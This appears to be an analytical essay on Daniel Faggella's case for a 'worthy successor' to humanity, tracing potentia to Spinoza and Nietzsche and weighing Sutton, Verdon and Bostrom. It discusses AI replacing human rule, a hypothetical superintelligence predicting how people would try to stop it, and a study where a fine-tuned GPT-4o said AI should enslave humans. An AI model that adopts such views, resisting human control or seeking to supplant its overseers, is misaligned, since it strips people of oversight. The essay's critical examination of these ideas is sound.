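# Daniel Faggella on potentia and the expansion of value beyond humanity

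## Who Daniel Faggella is and what he means by potentia

Daniel Faggella is an American AI market researcher, podcast host and essayist who argues that humanity should eventually hand the future to an intelligence greater than its own. He founded and runs Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, which studies how large companies use AI, and he hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about what should come after humans. He also organises "Worthy Successor" symposia, including one in San Francisco, which Kylie Robison covered for WIRED in *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World* (June 2025), and one in New York that September. His argument rests on potentia, a Latin word he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza and uses for the powers by which living and intelligent things persist and act. Faggella thinks the growth of these powers matters more than the survival of any species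 that has them, including humans.

Faggella's day job at Emerj is mostly separate from his philosophy. He told Koetsier in *After AGI with Dan Faggella* that Emerj focuses mainly on where AI brings a return for banks, drug companies and retailers, and that an hour with the chief information officer of Goldman Sachs is spent on banking. He has interviewed nearly a thousand AI leaders and executives. Most of the executives, he said, do not want to discuss a posthuman future; they expect their children to be enjoying the family lake house in twenty years. The interviews therefore show that he knows the industry well, but they don't measure support for his views. His own route into the subject began in positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, he told the journalist Robert Wright in Wright's *AI After Us* (2026).

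Faggella presents his philosophy mainly on The Trajectory, whose guests include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. Faggella's *Benjamin Bratton*, the thirtieth interview in its "Worthy Successor" series, is about intelligence as a planetary process. He also interviews doubters, such as the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who called AI a "deep fake of intelligence" in the previous episode.

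The symposia draw a friendlier crowd. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel described the New York meeting, an invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Samuel calls such people "successionists", meaning they think AI may rightly replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence.

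### The worthy successor

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart found that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions, and sorted them into a taxonomy. Where the threshold lies matters little to Faggella's argument, because he is interested in minds far beyond it.

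He calls the mind he hopes for a worthy successor, and he has defined it in more than one way. Sutner, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, quotes a written version: an entity that exceeds all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" implies that moral value follows from the other three. In the version that WIRED reported from San Francisco, a worthy successor is a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, and not humanity, steer the future of life. A machine that outdid humanity in every ability, but that nobody would gladly put in charge, would be worthy under the first definition but not the second.

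Faggella does not expect such a being to arise by default. He told Koetsier that giving vast computing power to "the first thing that smells like strong AI" would not automatically produce something that spreads value through the galaxy. He fears an arms race and wants coordination to prevent one.

Faggella maps the debate on a three-by-three grid he calls the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. Wood and Chace, who host the London Futurists podcast, heard him present it at a conference in Panama City and later interviewed him about it. The columns are destinations. "Preservation" bars anything that comes close to surpassing humans, including brain implants. "Progression" permits enhanced brains and even strong AI, but keeps human identity and values at the core. "Ascension" is the hope that intelligence will rise beyond humans as humans rose beyond fish. The rows are methods: strict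 control, collaboration through treaties and international bodies, or open development with no regulation. Faggella told Koetsier that he leans towards collaborative ascension, an unusual position on the grid, but that it may make sense to stay at collaborative progression for a while first. He added that none of these labels is permanent, including his own.

### What counts as potentia

Faggella has an essay on potentia on his website and also uses the word in interviews. When Koetsier asked whether he would upload his mind or wire his brain to a machine once AGI arrived, Faggella said he would love to take part in the "blossoming of Potentia" into the universe, an idea he credited to Spinoza. But he doubted that he would be of any use. He imagined minds that would run on computers the size of planets and surpass him a billion times over in speed, creativity, qualia (the felt qualities of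 experience, such as the taste of coffee) and "many things beyond human imagination".

Potentia covers more than that list. It includes whatever helps a creature persist or act, such as eyes and ears, legs and wings, memory, reasoning, and the capacity for attachment or fear. Faggella names several of these himself. The definition that Sutner quotes includes intelligence and the ability to survive. Faggella also includes feeling, in the form of qualia, and movement on a vast scale. He said on Sutner's podcast that keeping "the torch of life" alive would mean an intelligence able to populate galaxies and perhaps escape into other dimensions. The idea extends easily to new senses, although neither of these interviews mentions them.

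The most important entry may be the powers that nobody has imagined yet. Faggella told Koetsier that humanity "bubbled up" from fish with legs, and before that from simple cells and drifting amino acids. A human life holds more richness than an amino acid's existence, and he presumes that as much richness again lies above the human level. If so, any list of valuable powers that a human writes today leaves most of them out, much as a list by a creature without eyes would leave out colour.

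Potentia also includes more than pleasure. In the same interview, Faggella said the best ending he could personally hope for was to be uploaded into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware, where he would live through a trillion simulated years of bliss in what might be six hours of ordinary time. He called this charity, and said it would last until the greater intelligence found something "actually productive" to do with the hardware. Someone who thought only happiness mattered would have reason to end that bliss for productive work only if the work produced even more happiness. Faggella ranks the work above the bliss without adding that condition.

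### Spinoza's striving, and what Faggella changes

Spinoza's *Ethics* appeared in 1677, shortly after his death, and proceeds like a geometry book, from definitions and axioms to numbered propositions. In proposition 6 of part 3, he states that each thing, as far as it can by its own power, strives to persevere in its being. He calls this striving *conatus*, the Latin term. Spinoza argues that nothing has in its own nature anything that could destroy it, so destruction always comes from outside. Each finite thing also expresses, in a limited way, the power by which God or Nature exists and acts, and it therefore opposes whatever could take its existence away. In the next proposition, he adds that this striving is the thing's actual essence.

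Long before Spinoza, the Stoics taught that animals strive to preserve themselves. He extended the idea to everything that exists, including stones and tables, so the striving need not involve a wish or a plan.

Spinoza brings in ethics in definition 8 of part 4: "By virtue and power I understand the same thing." A person's virtue, on this account, is human nature itself, so far as it has the power to bring about effects that follow from its laws alone. The highest power he finds in people is understanding, rather than brute force, and he thinks they gain most of it in one another's company. In his system, joy is the passage to a greater power of acting, and sadness is the passage to a lesser one.

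Yamaki and Churiki, in *Conatus as Viability*, translate the scheme into the mathematics of dynamical systems. They write a thing's potentia as a function P(x, t), its viability in state x at time t. An affect, such as joy or sadness, is the rate at which P changes. Conatus becomes a constraint on the expected value of that rate:

E[dP/dt] ≥ 0

Faggella departs from his source in two ways. A thing whose power only holds steady has a rate of zero and still meets the source's condition, but Faggella's "blossoming" requires the rate to stay above zero forever. More importantly, P belongs to one system, the one that strives, while Faggella's potentia belongs to life as a whole and can keep rising as the creatures that carry it die out and others replace them.

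Faggella keeps a good deal of Spinoza. Both men treat humans as a part of nature under the same laws as the rest, and both tie worth to power. Spinoza also welcomes growth in power, but he means growth in the power that belongs to a thing's own nature. A horse improves by gaining more of the power that belongs to horses. In the preface to part 4, he warns that passing to a greater perfection does not mean changing from one essence into another, since a horse "is destroyed as much" if it turns into a man as if it turns into an insect. By that standard, a future in which humans give way to something mightier is no improvement for humans.

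A defender of Faggella might argue that the growth belongs to something larger than the horse, such as life on Earth taken as a single composite individual. The growth could not belong to nature as a whole, because for Spinoza nature's power is already infinite. Spinoza allows for composite individuals and holds that one stays the same when new parts replace old ones, but only if the new parts have the same nature as the old. A machine that replaces a human being does not obviously meet that condition.

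Faggella also needs some beings to be objectively worth more than others, a view that is hard to support from Spinoza. Moauro, in *The Limits of Spinoza's Perfectionism*, argues that Spinoza rejects any theory that grounds good and evil in a real property of perfection, because such a theory conflicts with his belief that everything happens by necessity. On Moauro's reading, Spinoza treats talk of perfection in ethics as a kind of fiction. Other scholars read Spinoza as a perfectionist who locates the good in the development of natural capacities. That reading suits Faggella better, but the capacities that count are still those of the being in question. The claim that potentia should grow through all life, whichever beings carry it, is Faggella's own and needs a separate defence.

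### Axiological cosmism and its forerunners

Faggella calls his wider outlook axiological cosmism. Axiology is the branch of philosophy that deals with value, and "cosmism" refers to the scale of the outlook. He holds that the purpose of intelligence is to expand what is possible and valuable, beyond serving human needs. According to the WIRED report, he cites Spinoza and Friedrich Nietzsche for the idea that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered, and that the task is to build something that can find it. His two requirements for a successor, consciousness and a capacity for open-ended development, come from the same idea.

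Nietzsche adds a restlessness that Spinoza lacks. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85), the prophet tells a crowd that what is great in man is that he is a bridge and not a goal. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche attacks the idea that living things aim above all to preserve themselves, and blames Spinoza for it by name. He writes that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that survival is only a frequent result. Replacing Spinoza's conatus with this drive gives a view close to Faggella's, in which the goal is not to stay as one is.

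Nietzsche would not have fully shared Faggella's view, however. Early in *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, he says that the human being is an end, and he asks which type of human to cultivate rather than what should succeed humanity in the order of species. Faggella adopts Nietzsche's image of humanity as a bridge and his search for new values, but applies them to a successor that need not be human.

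Faggella acknowledges Spinoza and Nietzsche as influences. His connection to the other thinkers who invite comparison is mostly that their ideas are similar. Science fiction probably contributed little, since he told Koetsier that he has "very limited exposure to fiction".

The word cosmism recalls a Russian movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Its founding figure, the librarian Nikolai Fyodorov, wanted science to conquer death and settle space. These goals resemble Faggella's, but Fyodorov's purpose was to resurrect every human being who had ever lived, and he detested the kind of progress in which each generation profits from the disappearance of the last. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the pioneer of rocket theory, is much closer to Faggella. He imagined perfected beings spreading across the planets and painlessly ending imperfect forms of life.

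Like Faggella, the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin took a long view of evolution. *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955) traces a rise in complexity and consciousness from matter through life to a layer of shared thought around the Earth. Teilhard believed this process converges on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ and in which individual persons survive. Faggella also describes an ascent, but he gives it no end point and does not promise that individual persons will survive.

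Faggella has at least had contact with Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who heads SingularityNET. Wood and Chace note that Goertzel was lead organiser of the Panama City conference where Faggella presented his matrix, though this is little evidence of who learned what from whom. Goertzel also looks forward to minds far beyond the human in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), which names joy, growth and choice as its basic values. Valuing choice gives a cosmist a reason to let people decline a successor, even a magnificent one, that valuing growth alone would not.

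## The flame and the torch: his case against permanent human rule

Faggella often explains his outlook by comparing humanity to a torch and saying that what matters is the flame it carries. Other torches carried the flame before, and others could carry it later. Nobody mourns a burnt-out torch while the fire still burns, so the image makes it easier to accept something else taking over from humanity. How persuasive the image should be depends on what the flame is, and Faggella's descriptions of it differ.

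In Samuel's article for Vox, the flame is consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value. On Sutner's podcast, Faggella spoke of keeping "the torch of life" alive. There the torch itself stands for life, which is what has to last. In *Brian Thomas Swimme*, the notes to an interview with the cosmologist, Faggella likewise expects AI to expand "the process of life beyond humanity". When he talks about potentia blossoming through the universe, potentia itself seems to be what is worth carrying.

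The choice between these readings decides what would count as the flame going out:

| Possible future | Flame as consciousness | Flame as life | Flame as potentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans live well for a million years and never change | Still lit | Still lit | Lit, but no longer growing |
| Machines that feel nothing replace all life and fill the galaxy | Out | Out, unless the machines count as alive | Brighter in most ways, but without felt experience |
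| Humans die out and other animals survive | Dimmer | Still lit | Much dimmer |

The million good years are a problem only on the potentia reading, so Faggella's case against permanent human rule needs that reading. Taken alone, though, it might let him welcome the machines that feel nothing, if their other powers made up for the lack of feeling. He rules this out by requiring a successor to be conscious as well as capable of open-ended development, which he calls autopoiesis. The flame that meets both requirements is conscious life whose powers keep growing.

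The consciousness requirement would be hard to apply, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. Faggella titled his interview with the astronomer Martin Rees "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", and a later one with the philosopher Susan Schneider "Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not". If a machine can be highly intelligent without being conscious, people might step aside for one that isn't conscious and put the flame out by mistake.

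A torch can also light another torch and go on burning, so the image is no reason to think that humans must fade once something greater exists. Faggella believes they must, but he needs a separate argument for that.

### The argument step by step

Faggella argues mostly through analogies and examples. Set out in order, his case against permanent human rule runs roughly like this:

1. Every species is temporary, including ours.
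2. Earlier forms of life gave rise to beings with new powers, and those powers brought new goods.
3. Most of the value that could exist is still undiscovered.
4. Humans are unlikely to be the best carriers of value for ever.
5. So a future fixed on human rule would halt the growth that made humans valuable.

The claim that species are temporary is factual, and mostly true. A typical mammal species lasts something like a million years. Faggella went further when he told Koetsier he suspects humans must "attenuate", his word for fading out, because everything before them has. That last claim is too strong, since bacteria are among the oldest forms of life and still outweigh all the animals on Earth many times over. And even if a species is bound to end, people still have to decide whether to hasten the end or put it off, as doctors do when they treat patients who will eventually die.

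Species also end in different ways. The fish with legs that Faggella often mentions are gone, but they have living descendants, including humans. A species replaced by machines would have no descendants unless its machines counted as its children. Faggella's argument treats the two cases alike, though the difference matters to someone who cares about ancestry.

The second premise mixes fact with moral judgement. Biologists can roughly date when eyes, nervous systems and language appeared, so the emergence of new powers is a fact. Calling the results good is a judgement, though most people share it about friendship or music. Swimme describes humanity as an expression of a much larger creative process and asks how people might take part in it wisely, while others ask how people can stay relevant. Calling the process "creative" implies some approval, but it also produced the malaria parasite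 and its impressive powers.

Nobody can check how much value is still undiscovered. Faggella's evidence that there is more to find is the development from amino acids to humans, which he expects to continue. His argument is partly a prediction about what minds could become and partly a moral claim, because it assumes that unknown experiences would be good as well as strange.

Faggella argues that humans won't always be the best carriers of the flame by comparing abilities. He told Koetsier that people do not let goldfinches or woodlice set criminal law or reroute the sewers, because it would be very hard to run a society that way. He expects human advice to be about as useful to a mind the size of a planet as those animals' advice would be to people.

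This counts heavily against keeping humans exactly as they are, but less against letting them extend their own minds gradually while staying in charge. Faggella calls the merging of human minds with a greater intelligence a "sparkling and lovely vision", but he thinks believing in it takes a childlike faith in one's own specialness. He objects that if the new minds are a billion times faster and more creative, even a much-improved human has little to add.

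The conclusion needs two more premises that Faggella tends to assume. One is the factual claim that human rule would halt the growth. People who kept political control could still make discoveries, enhance themselves and build minds greater than their own under human law. Growth might then be slower, or might stop at some ceiling, but it would not have to stop where it is today. To conclude that it would halt, Faggella has to suppose that minds far above ours could not stay under human authority for long.

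Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and a friend of Faggella's, has a similar worry but comes to the opposite conclusion. Faggella says Yampolskiy thinks humanity will survive only under very strict control, with AI as a tool at most.

The other missing premise is the moral claim that the growth ought to continue even if the present rulers lose their place. Without it, someone could accept every factual claim about evolution and conclude only that permanent human rule would have a drawback. Faggella defended a similar premise at the New York symposium, where he objected to tying morality "eternally to 23 chromosomes". (A human cell normally has 23 pairs.) He means that species membership is a biological fact and cannot by itself settle who matters.

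Yampolskiy rejects this too. Faggella told Koetsier that for Yampolskiy, who has children, value continues through his own consciousness and his bloodline. On this view, a being as far above humans as humans are above earthworms would count for nothing, however rich its experience, because it would not be human. Faggella has the stronger argument here, since it is hard to see why a being that suffered or loved as humans do should count for nothing because it isn't human. But his case against permanent human rule needs more than this. A person can agree that posthuman minds would matter morally and still deny that they should govern, just as a citizen can think foreigners matter as much as anyone without thinking they should run the country.

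### Horseshoe crabs, humans and AGI

Faggella also compares a horseshoe crab, a human and an AGI. The human has many powers that the crab lacks, and the AGI would have many that the human lacks. Anyone who thinks the world gained when beings with more powers than crabs appeared should, by the same reasoning, expect it to gain again when beings with more powers than humans appear.

The crab is a good choice because it has lasted so long. Horseshoe crabs have kept much the same body for more than 400 million years, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000. If persistence were all that mattered, the crab would be the better model for the future. Most people prefer a world that also has language, mathematics and jokes, so they already value something besides survival. If ancient crabs had been able to freeze the world in the state that suited them, none of those goods would exist, and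 few humans would call that a wise decision.

The comparison works well so far. It shows that a being can be wrong to treat its own way of life as the limit of what is worth having, and might have no way to find out. A crab cannot imagine what it is missing in a string quartet, and humans may be missing something just as large.

The comparison does not show that the crabs should have given way. People are often glad of the results of events that nobody had a duty to bring about. A woman whose grandparents met as refugees can be glad they met without thinking anyone ought to have started the war that displaced them. The judges are also all human, and humans naturally rank highly the things that humans can do. Faggella asks them to trust that an AGI's goods would deserve the same ranking, before anyone has experienced those goods.

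The biology supports his premises better than his conclusion. Horseshoe crabs are not human ancestors, since the two lines separated more than 500 million years ago. The crabs are still here, so they did not have to disappear for humans to arrive. On this example, greater powers can appear while older creatures survive.

Drug companies catch hundreds of thousands of horseshoe crabs a year and draw some of their blood to test injections for bacterial contamination. They return most of the crabs to the sea, but some die. Fishermen cut up others for bait. Few of the people involved have anything against crabs. A human who takes the comparison seriously has reason to hope for new kinds of value, but also to ask what a more powerful being will want from humans.

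### Why he wants to go slower

Faggella holds these premises but considers the present race to build AGI reckless, and he denies that he is advocating "the destruction of man". He favours slowing the race down because its winner might be powerful without being worthy, in which case humans would lose their place and nothing better would take it. Someone else could accept all of the same premises and want AGI built as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the pro-speed movement called effective accelerationism, comes close to that view.

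This caution makes sense on Faggella's own assumptions. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that someone who counts all future lives should care far more about whether a great future arrives than about when. He estimated that cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The more value Faggella expects from a worthy successor, the stronger his reason to wait, as long as waiting improves the odds of getting one. The same reasoning is less comforting for people alive now, because it gives their lives almost no weight compared with the value of a future spread across galaxies.

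Faggella's grid of AI futures separates destination from method. He numbers the destinations 1 to 3, from preservation to ascension, and letters the methods A to C, from control to openness. The collaborative ascension he favoured when he spoke to Koetsier in early 2024 is B3. His argument about the flame explains why he chose ascension, but he chose collaboration because of his estimate of the danger, and new evidence about AI could change that choice without changing his philosophy.

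Faggella offers the grid as a guide for conversation, because he thinks the quarrel between accelerationists and "doomers" hides how varied people's hopes are. It also shows who could work together. He places Yoshua Bengio squarely in B2, collaborative progression. Faggella said Bengio naturally leans towards open technology but has come to favour coordination because he thinks openly released AI could be too dangerous. Bengio wants to keep human values at the core and is open to a gradual ascension eventually. Faggella would accept staying in B2 first, so the two could support much the same policies for the next few years.

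Yampolskiy falls on the line between A1 and A2, under strict control. Faggella finds that people who want preservation tend to be drawn to control, because only a very strong authority could hold back both AI and brain implants. He adds that control does not have to be authoritarian but risks becoming so.

Between 2024 and 2026, Faggella changed his emphasis more than his position. When he launched The Trajectory, in Emerj's *Introducing ‘The Trajectory’*, he called disputes over speed and safety "minor disagreements" compared with the question of what AI is for, and promised no more "small talk" about short-term policy. Yet by spring 2026 he had made at least eleven episodes on AGI governance and five on US-China relations. His guests included an official from a United Nations research centre and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose episode he titled "Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable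 AI".

Faggella still had the same goal, and his Worthy Successor series had reached its twenty-sixth episode by then. In January 2026 he and Wright discussed whether he counts as a "successionist", how successionism compares with accelerationism, and which kinds of succession to avoid.

### What he expects for people alive now

Human rule could end while the human species survives, and the species could also dwindle without anyone being killed. Faggella's argument, if it succeeds, counts only against permanent rule, but he expects a much bleaker outcome than it requires. He told Sutner that once AGI exists humanity will probably "fade out" before long, and that the bigger question is whether this happens in a friendly way or a bad one. He does not expect people to have much control over it, though they might be able to arrange "a nice way of bowing out". If he is right, humans will have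 nearly all their influence over their successor before they build it.

"Fade out" could mean falling birth rates, most people uploading their minds to computers, or a massacre. These outcomes are very different for the people involved, so a promise of a friendly ending means little until someone says which of them it rules out.

Faggella is more specific about the near future. He told Sutner that most people will have an AI agent with them all the time. He told Koetsier that screen time has already peaked, because people have to sleep, but that algorithms fill a growing share of it. YouTube's software now picks from existing videos, but he expects that software will soon generate the whole experience for one person, using that person's past preferences and bodily responses. He would like to look out of his window in Boston on a dark evening and see a purple sky with a dragon in it. He thought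 this needed almost no new technology apart from better virtual-reality headsets.

After that, he expects some people to connect their brains to machines. He thinks this may help bring about AGI and might help make it conscious. He would be willing to join and let the larger system have his data. Once the system exists, however, he sees no lasting role for people like himself, and the best he hopes for is the uploaded bliss he calls charity.

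Koetsier would instead accept a little augmentation, keep his individuality and explore the galaxy, like the ageless travellers in Poul Anderson's novel *The Boat of a Million Years*. When he said he looked forward to seeing how things developed over the next five to thirty years, Faggella replied that they might have only two or three years.

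## Whether greater powers bring greater value

People who agree with Faggella that a machine could one day have value may still disagree with him about which machines would. In the written definition that Sutner and Ajao quote, moral value comes "subsequently" to capability, intelligence and the ability to survive. Engineers can measure those three at least roughly, but nobody knows how to measure moral value, so judging which machines would have it depends heavily on what "subsequently" means.

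The claim that powers come before value might mean only that the powers come earlier, in which case the value might never follow. It might mean that value follows automatically once the powers are great enough. Or it might mean that value depends on powers, as enjoying a symphony depends on being able to hear and to remember the last few bars.

The idea that greater powers automatically bring greater value conflicts with Faggella's view that a worthy successor will not arise by default. It would also give him no reason to ask for consciousness as well as capability. The idea that value depends on powers fits his view better and is probably true, but it is not enough for his argument. More capability makes more value possible without making it likely, since a being can have every power that music requires and never make any.

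### Consciousness and autopoiesis

Faggella's two requirements for a successor close part of this gap. One is consciousness, by which he means felt experience. There must be something it is like to be the successor, as there presumably is for a dog but not for a thermostat. Without felt experience, nothing could go well or badly from the successor's own point of view. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a future full of technological marvels with nobody left to benefit from them, and called it a "Disneyland without children".

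The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, in the early 1970s to describe how a living cell keeps producing its own parts, including its membrane. By their definition, a bacterium that lives exactly as its ancestors did is fully autopoietic. Faggella wants a more ambitious kind of being, one that keeps evolving and generates new kinds of experience and value.

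The physicist Max Tegmark has a similar idea, Life 3.0, which is life that can redesign its own hardware as well as its software. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, discusses Tegmark and Faggella together and takes potentia to mean, as far as he can tell, "the spark of life". But Faggella needs potentia to rank possible successors, and the spark of life can't do that because every living thing has it. Tegmark's category does allow a ranking, but a machine could rebuild itself completely without ever feeling anything.

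Faggella requires both traits because a mind could be conscious and never change, and a machine could go on inventing things forever without being conscious. In January 2026, he and Wright discussed whether it matters if AI is sentient, and then went through the two traits. Because Faggella requires consciousness, he is committed to the view that sentience matters a great deal.

### Three possible successors

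Three imaginary machines make the disagreements easier to follow. The Spreader fills the galaxy with factories and telescopes, outwits every rival and feels nothing. The Basker is conscious and always in the same perfect bliss. The Explorer is also conscious, and keeps discovering goods that no earlier mind knew about.

Faggella would accept only the Explorer, but potentia alone might not lead him there, since other powers could make up for a lack of feeling. Suppose the Spreader scores 0 for feeling and 100 for all its other powers, the Basker scores 10 and 5, and the Explorer scores 5 and 10. Adding the scores gives:

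- Spreader: 0 + 100 = 100
- Basker: 10 + 5 = 15
- Explorer: 5 + 10 = 15

The Spreader wins easily. Giving feeling more weight doesn't solve the problem, because at any finite weight a Spreader with enough other powers would still win. Multiplying the scores gives 0, 50 and 50. The Spreader now has no value however far it spreads, but the Basker and the Explorer still tie, even though the Explorer's scores will be higher next year.

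The numbers are invented and Faggella gives no such formula, but they show that he has to treat consciousness as a condition for the other powers to count at all, and growth as a further condition. These two traits largely determine the choice of successor, and potentia matters much less than its place in his philosophy suggests.

### The case for the Basker

Kristian Rönn, who runs a start-up that works on governing AI hardware, represents a different ideal. Faggella titled their interview "A Blissful Successor Beyond Darwinian Life". Rönn's book *The Darwinian Trap* (2024) is about how competition rewards whatever wins, even when everyone ends up worse off. Natural selection gave animals pain because pain helped their genes spread, regardless of the animals' own welfare. Anyone who takes this seriously has a reason to distrust power as a measure of worth, since competition readily produces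 powerful things.

Michael Edward Johnson, a philosopher who also appeared in the series, has a theory of what makes an experience pleasant, called the Symmetry Theory of Valence. He assumes that a mathematical object could represent everything about an experience, and proposes that the more symmetrical this object is, the better the experience feels. This is still a conjecture, and nobody knows how to write down the object for even one human experience. If it were true, though, it would give a single scale for comparing the experiences of a human, a bat and a machine, and that scale would not measure power.

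A simple argument supports placing all value in experience. If a powerful being lost all its experiences, nothing good for it would seem to remain, whereas a happy being's happiness would still be good even if it lost most of its powers. Powers look like means. People value sight, for example, for what they see and what seeing lets them do. On this view, the Basker is a fine successor, and a better one than the Explorer if it feels better. The Explorer's discoveries matter only if they improve how somebody feels.

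Faggella can answer that whoever designs the bliss will know only a few of the possible experiences. He can draw on Johnson, who believes, according to The Trajectory's *Michael Johnson* (2025), that human experience is a tiny corner of a vast, mostly unexplored space of possible minds. The best state known today is probably mediocre, so anyone who cares only about happiness should want a long search before fixing a mind in one state, and would build an Explorer for a while.

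If the Explorer found the best possible experience and knew it was the best, a hedonist would tell it to stop searching, but Faggella would want it to continue. His remark to Koetsier that simulated bliss would be charity suggests the same. His position requires him to believe that discovery is good in itself, and the search for better experiences can't establish that.

Many people do share the belief. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user any experiences the user liked, and most people say they would not plug in. But some of that reluctance may come from attachment to the life they already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave for their real lives. When he told them nothing about those real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay.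 This counts against the idea that everyone finds a life of pleasant experience obviously inadequate, though slightly more than half would have left.

### Accepting whoever wins

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, expects succession whether or not anyone approves of it. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons in *Richard Sutton* (2025): no single body speaks for humanity or controls what it does, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that the future belongs to AI or to humans augmented by AI.

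This is a forecast, and Sutton told Patel that it could turn out well or badly. He welcomes the change because he sees it as a move from copying to design. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while people at least partly understand the AI they build, and the machines could go on to design their own successors. Sutton considers this move one of the great stages in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life. He thinks people should be proud of having started it.

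Martin Rees similarly sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that build their own successors, according to The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*. But in the title of his episode, stepping aside depends on whether those minds are conscious. Sutton doesn't mention consciousness in his four reasons, so they apply equally to the Spreader and the Explorer.

Sutton does have a moral argument, however. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a discussion in which he said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and warned against keeping them in an inferior position. This argument works only if the machines have interests of their own. It is a good reason not to enslave the Basker or the Explorer, but if nothing can be good or bad for the Spreader, switching it off does not wrong it.

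Guillaume Verdon's argument starts from physics, and the futurist Giulio Prisco (2024) explains it sympathetically in *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system, roughly its disorder, tends to rise until nothing much can happen. Living things stay orderly by taking in usable energy and giving off waste heat, which raises the entropy around them. Verdon draws on the physicist Jeremy England, who studies how matter supplied with energy from outside can organise itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. Prisco compares this to a bedroom that would slowly get messier by itself, where the universe speeds up the process by adding a teenager.

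The accelerationists argue that if the universe favours orderly systems that use a great deal of energy, people should build the most energetic ones they can, including AI. By this standard the Spreader would do very well and the Basker badly, unless its bliss required a lot of energy. Prisco objects that human hopes are part of the universe too, so its "will" can't be wholly indifferent to them.

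A simpler objection to Verdon's view is that people have no reason to promote something just because physics tends toward it. Burning a library raises entropy faster than reading its books, but that is no reason to burn it. Verdon's view is more persuasive as a warning about survival. A mind that competitors can easily destroy, as they could the Basker, will not carry value for long, whatever it feels. Faggella accepts this, since his definition includes the ability to survive, but unlike Verdon he also asks what the surviving mind is like.

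### Intelligence in the service of any goal

Bostrom gave the best-known reason to doubt that a very intelligent machine would be a good one. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent machine could therefore have the sole final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It could understand human morality perfectly well and use that knowledge to predict what people would do to stop it.

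A second idea in the same paper challenges Faggella's definition. Bostrom expects intelligent machines with very different goals to seek survival, resources and self-improvement, because these are useful for almost any goal. A capable paperclip maker would therefore strive to persist, as Spinoza said each thing does. It would exceed humanity in capability, intelligence and the ability to survive, but the galaxy of paperclips it made would have no moral value.

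Some philosophers think reason leads a mind towards morality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) that a rational being can see that its own good matters no more than anyone else's. If they are right, a machine that reasoned well enough might come to care about everyone. Bostrom's thesis could still be true, because a machine might recognise a moral truth without wanting to act on it, or might plan well without having the kind of reason they describe.

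Experiments on language models give limited support to Bostrom's thesis. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. A little extra training had made its apparent aims worse, and no large change in ability explains this. But the researchers had trained only one bad trait and others appeared with it, so goals in present systems may not vary as freely as the thesis allows in principle.

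Faggella can accept orthogonality, and his fear of an arms race makes more sense if he does, but he then has to give up the hope that capability will bring value by itself. His two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis, don't fully solve the problem either. A conscious mind could keep evolving forever and use its new powers to invent new kinds of cruelty. If autopoiesis just means producing new experiences, this mind passes the test. If it means producing new experiences that are good, the test already includes the moral judgement it was supposed to help with.

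The views give these verdicts on the three machines:

| View | Spreader | Basker | Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only experience counts | Worthless | Acceptable, and best if it feels best | Acceptable, and better than the Basker only if it feels better |
| Sutton's forecast | Acceptable if it prevails | Acceptable, but unlikely to prevail | Acceptable if it prevails |
| Verdon's thermodynamics | Very good | Poor, unless it uses a lot of energy | Good as far as it expands |
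| Potentia as a list of powers | Possibly the best of all | Low | Good, but may rank below the Spreader |
| Faggella's two traits | Unworthy | Unworthy | Worthy |

The orthogonality thesis has no row because it is not a claim about what is valuable. It implies that all three machines could be equally intelligent, so people could not use an intelligence test to find out which one they had built.

### Looking for consciousness in a machine

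Faggella's standard therefore depends on being able to tell the Spreader from the Explorer, and the Spreader might imitate the Explorer well. A machine trained on millions of human descriptions of joy can write another whether or not it feels joy.

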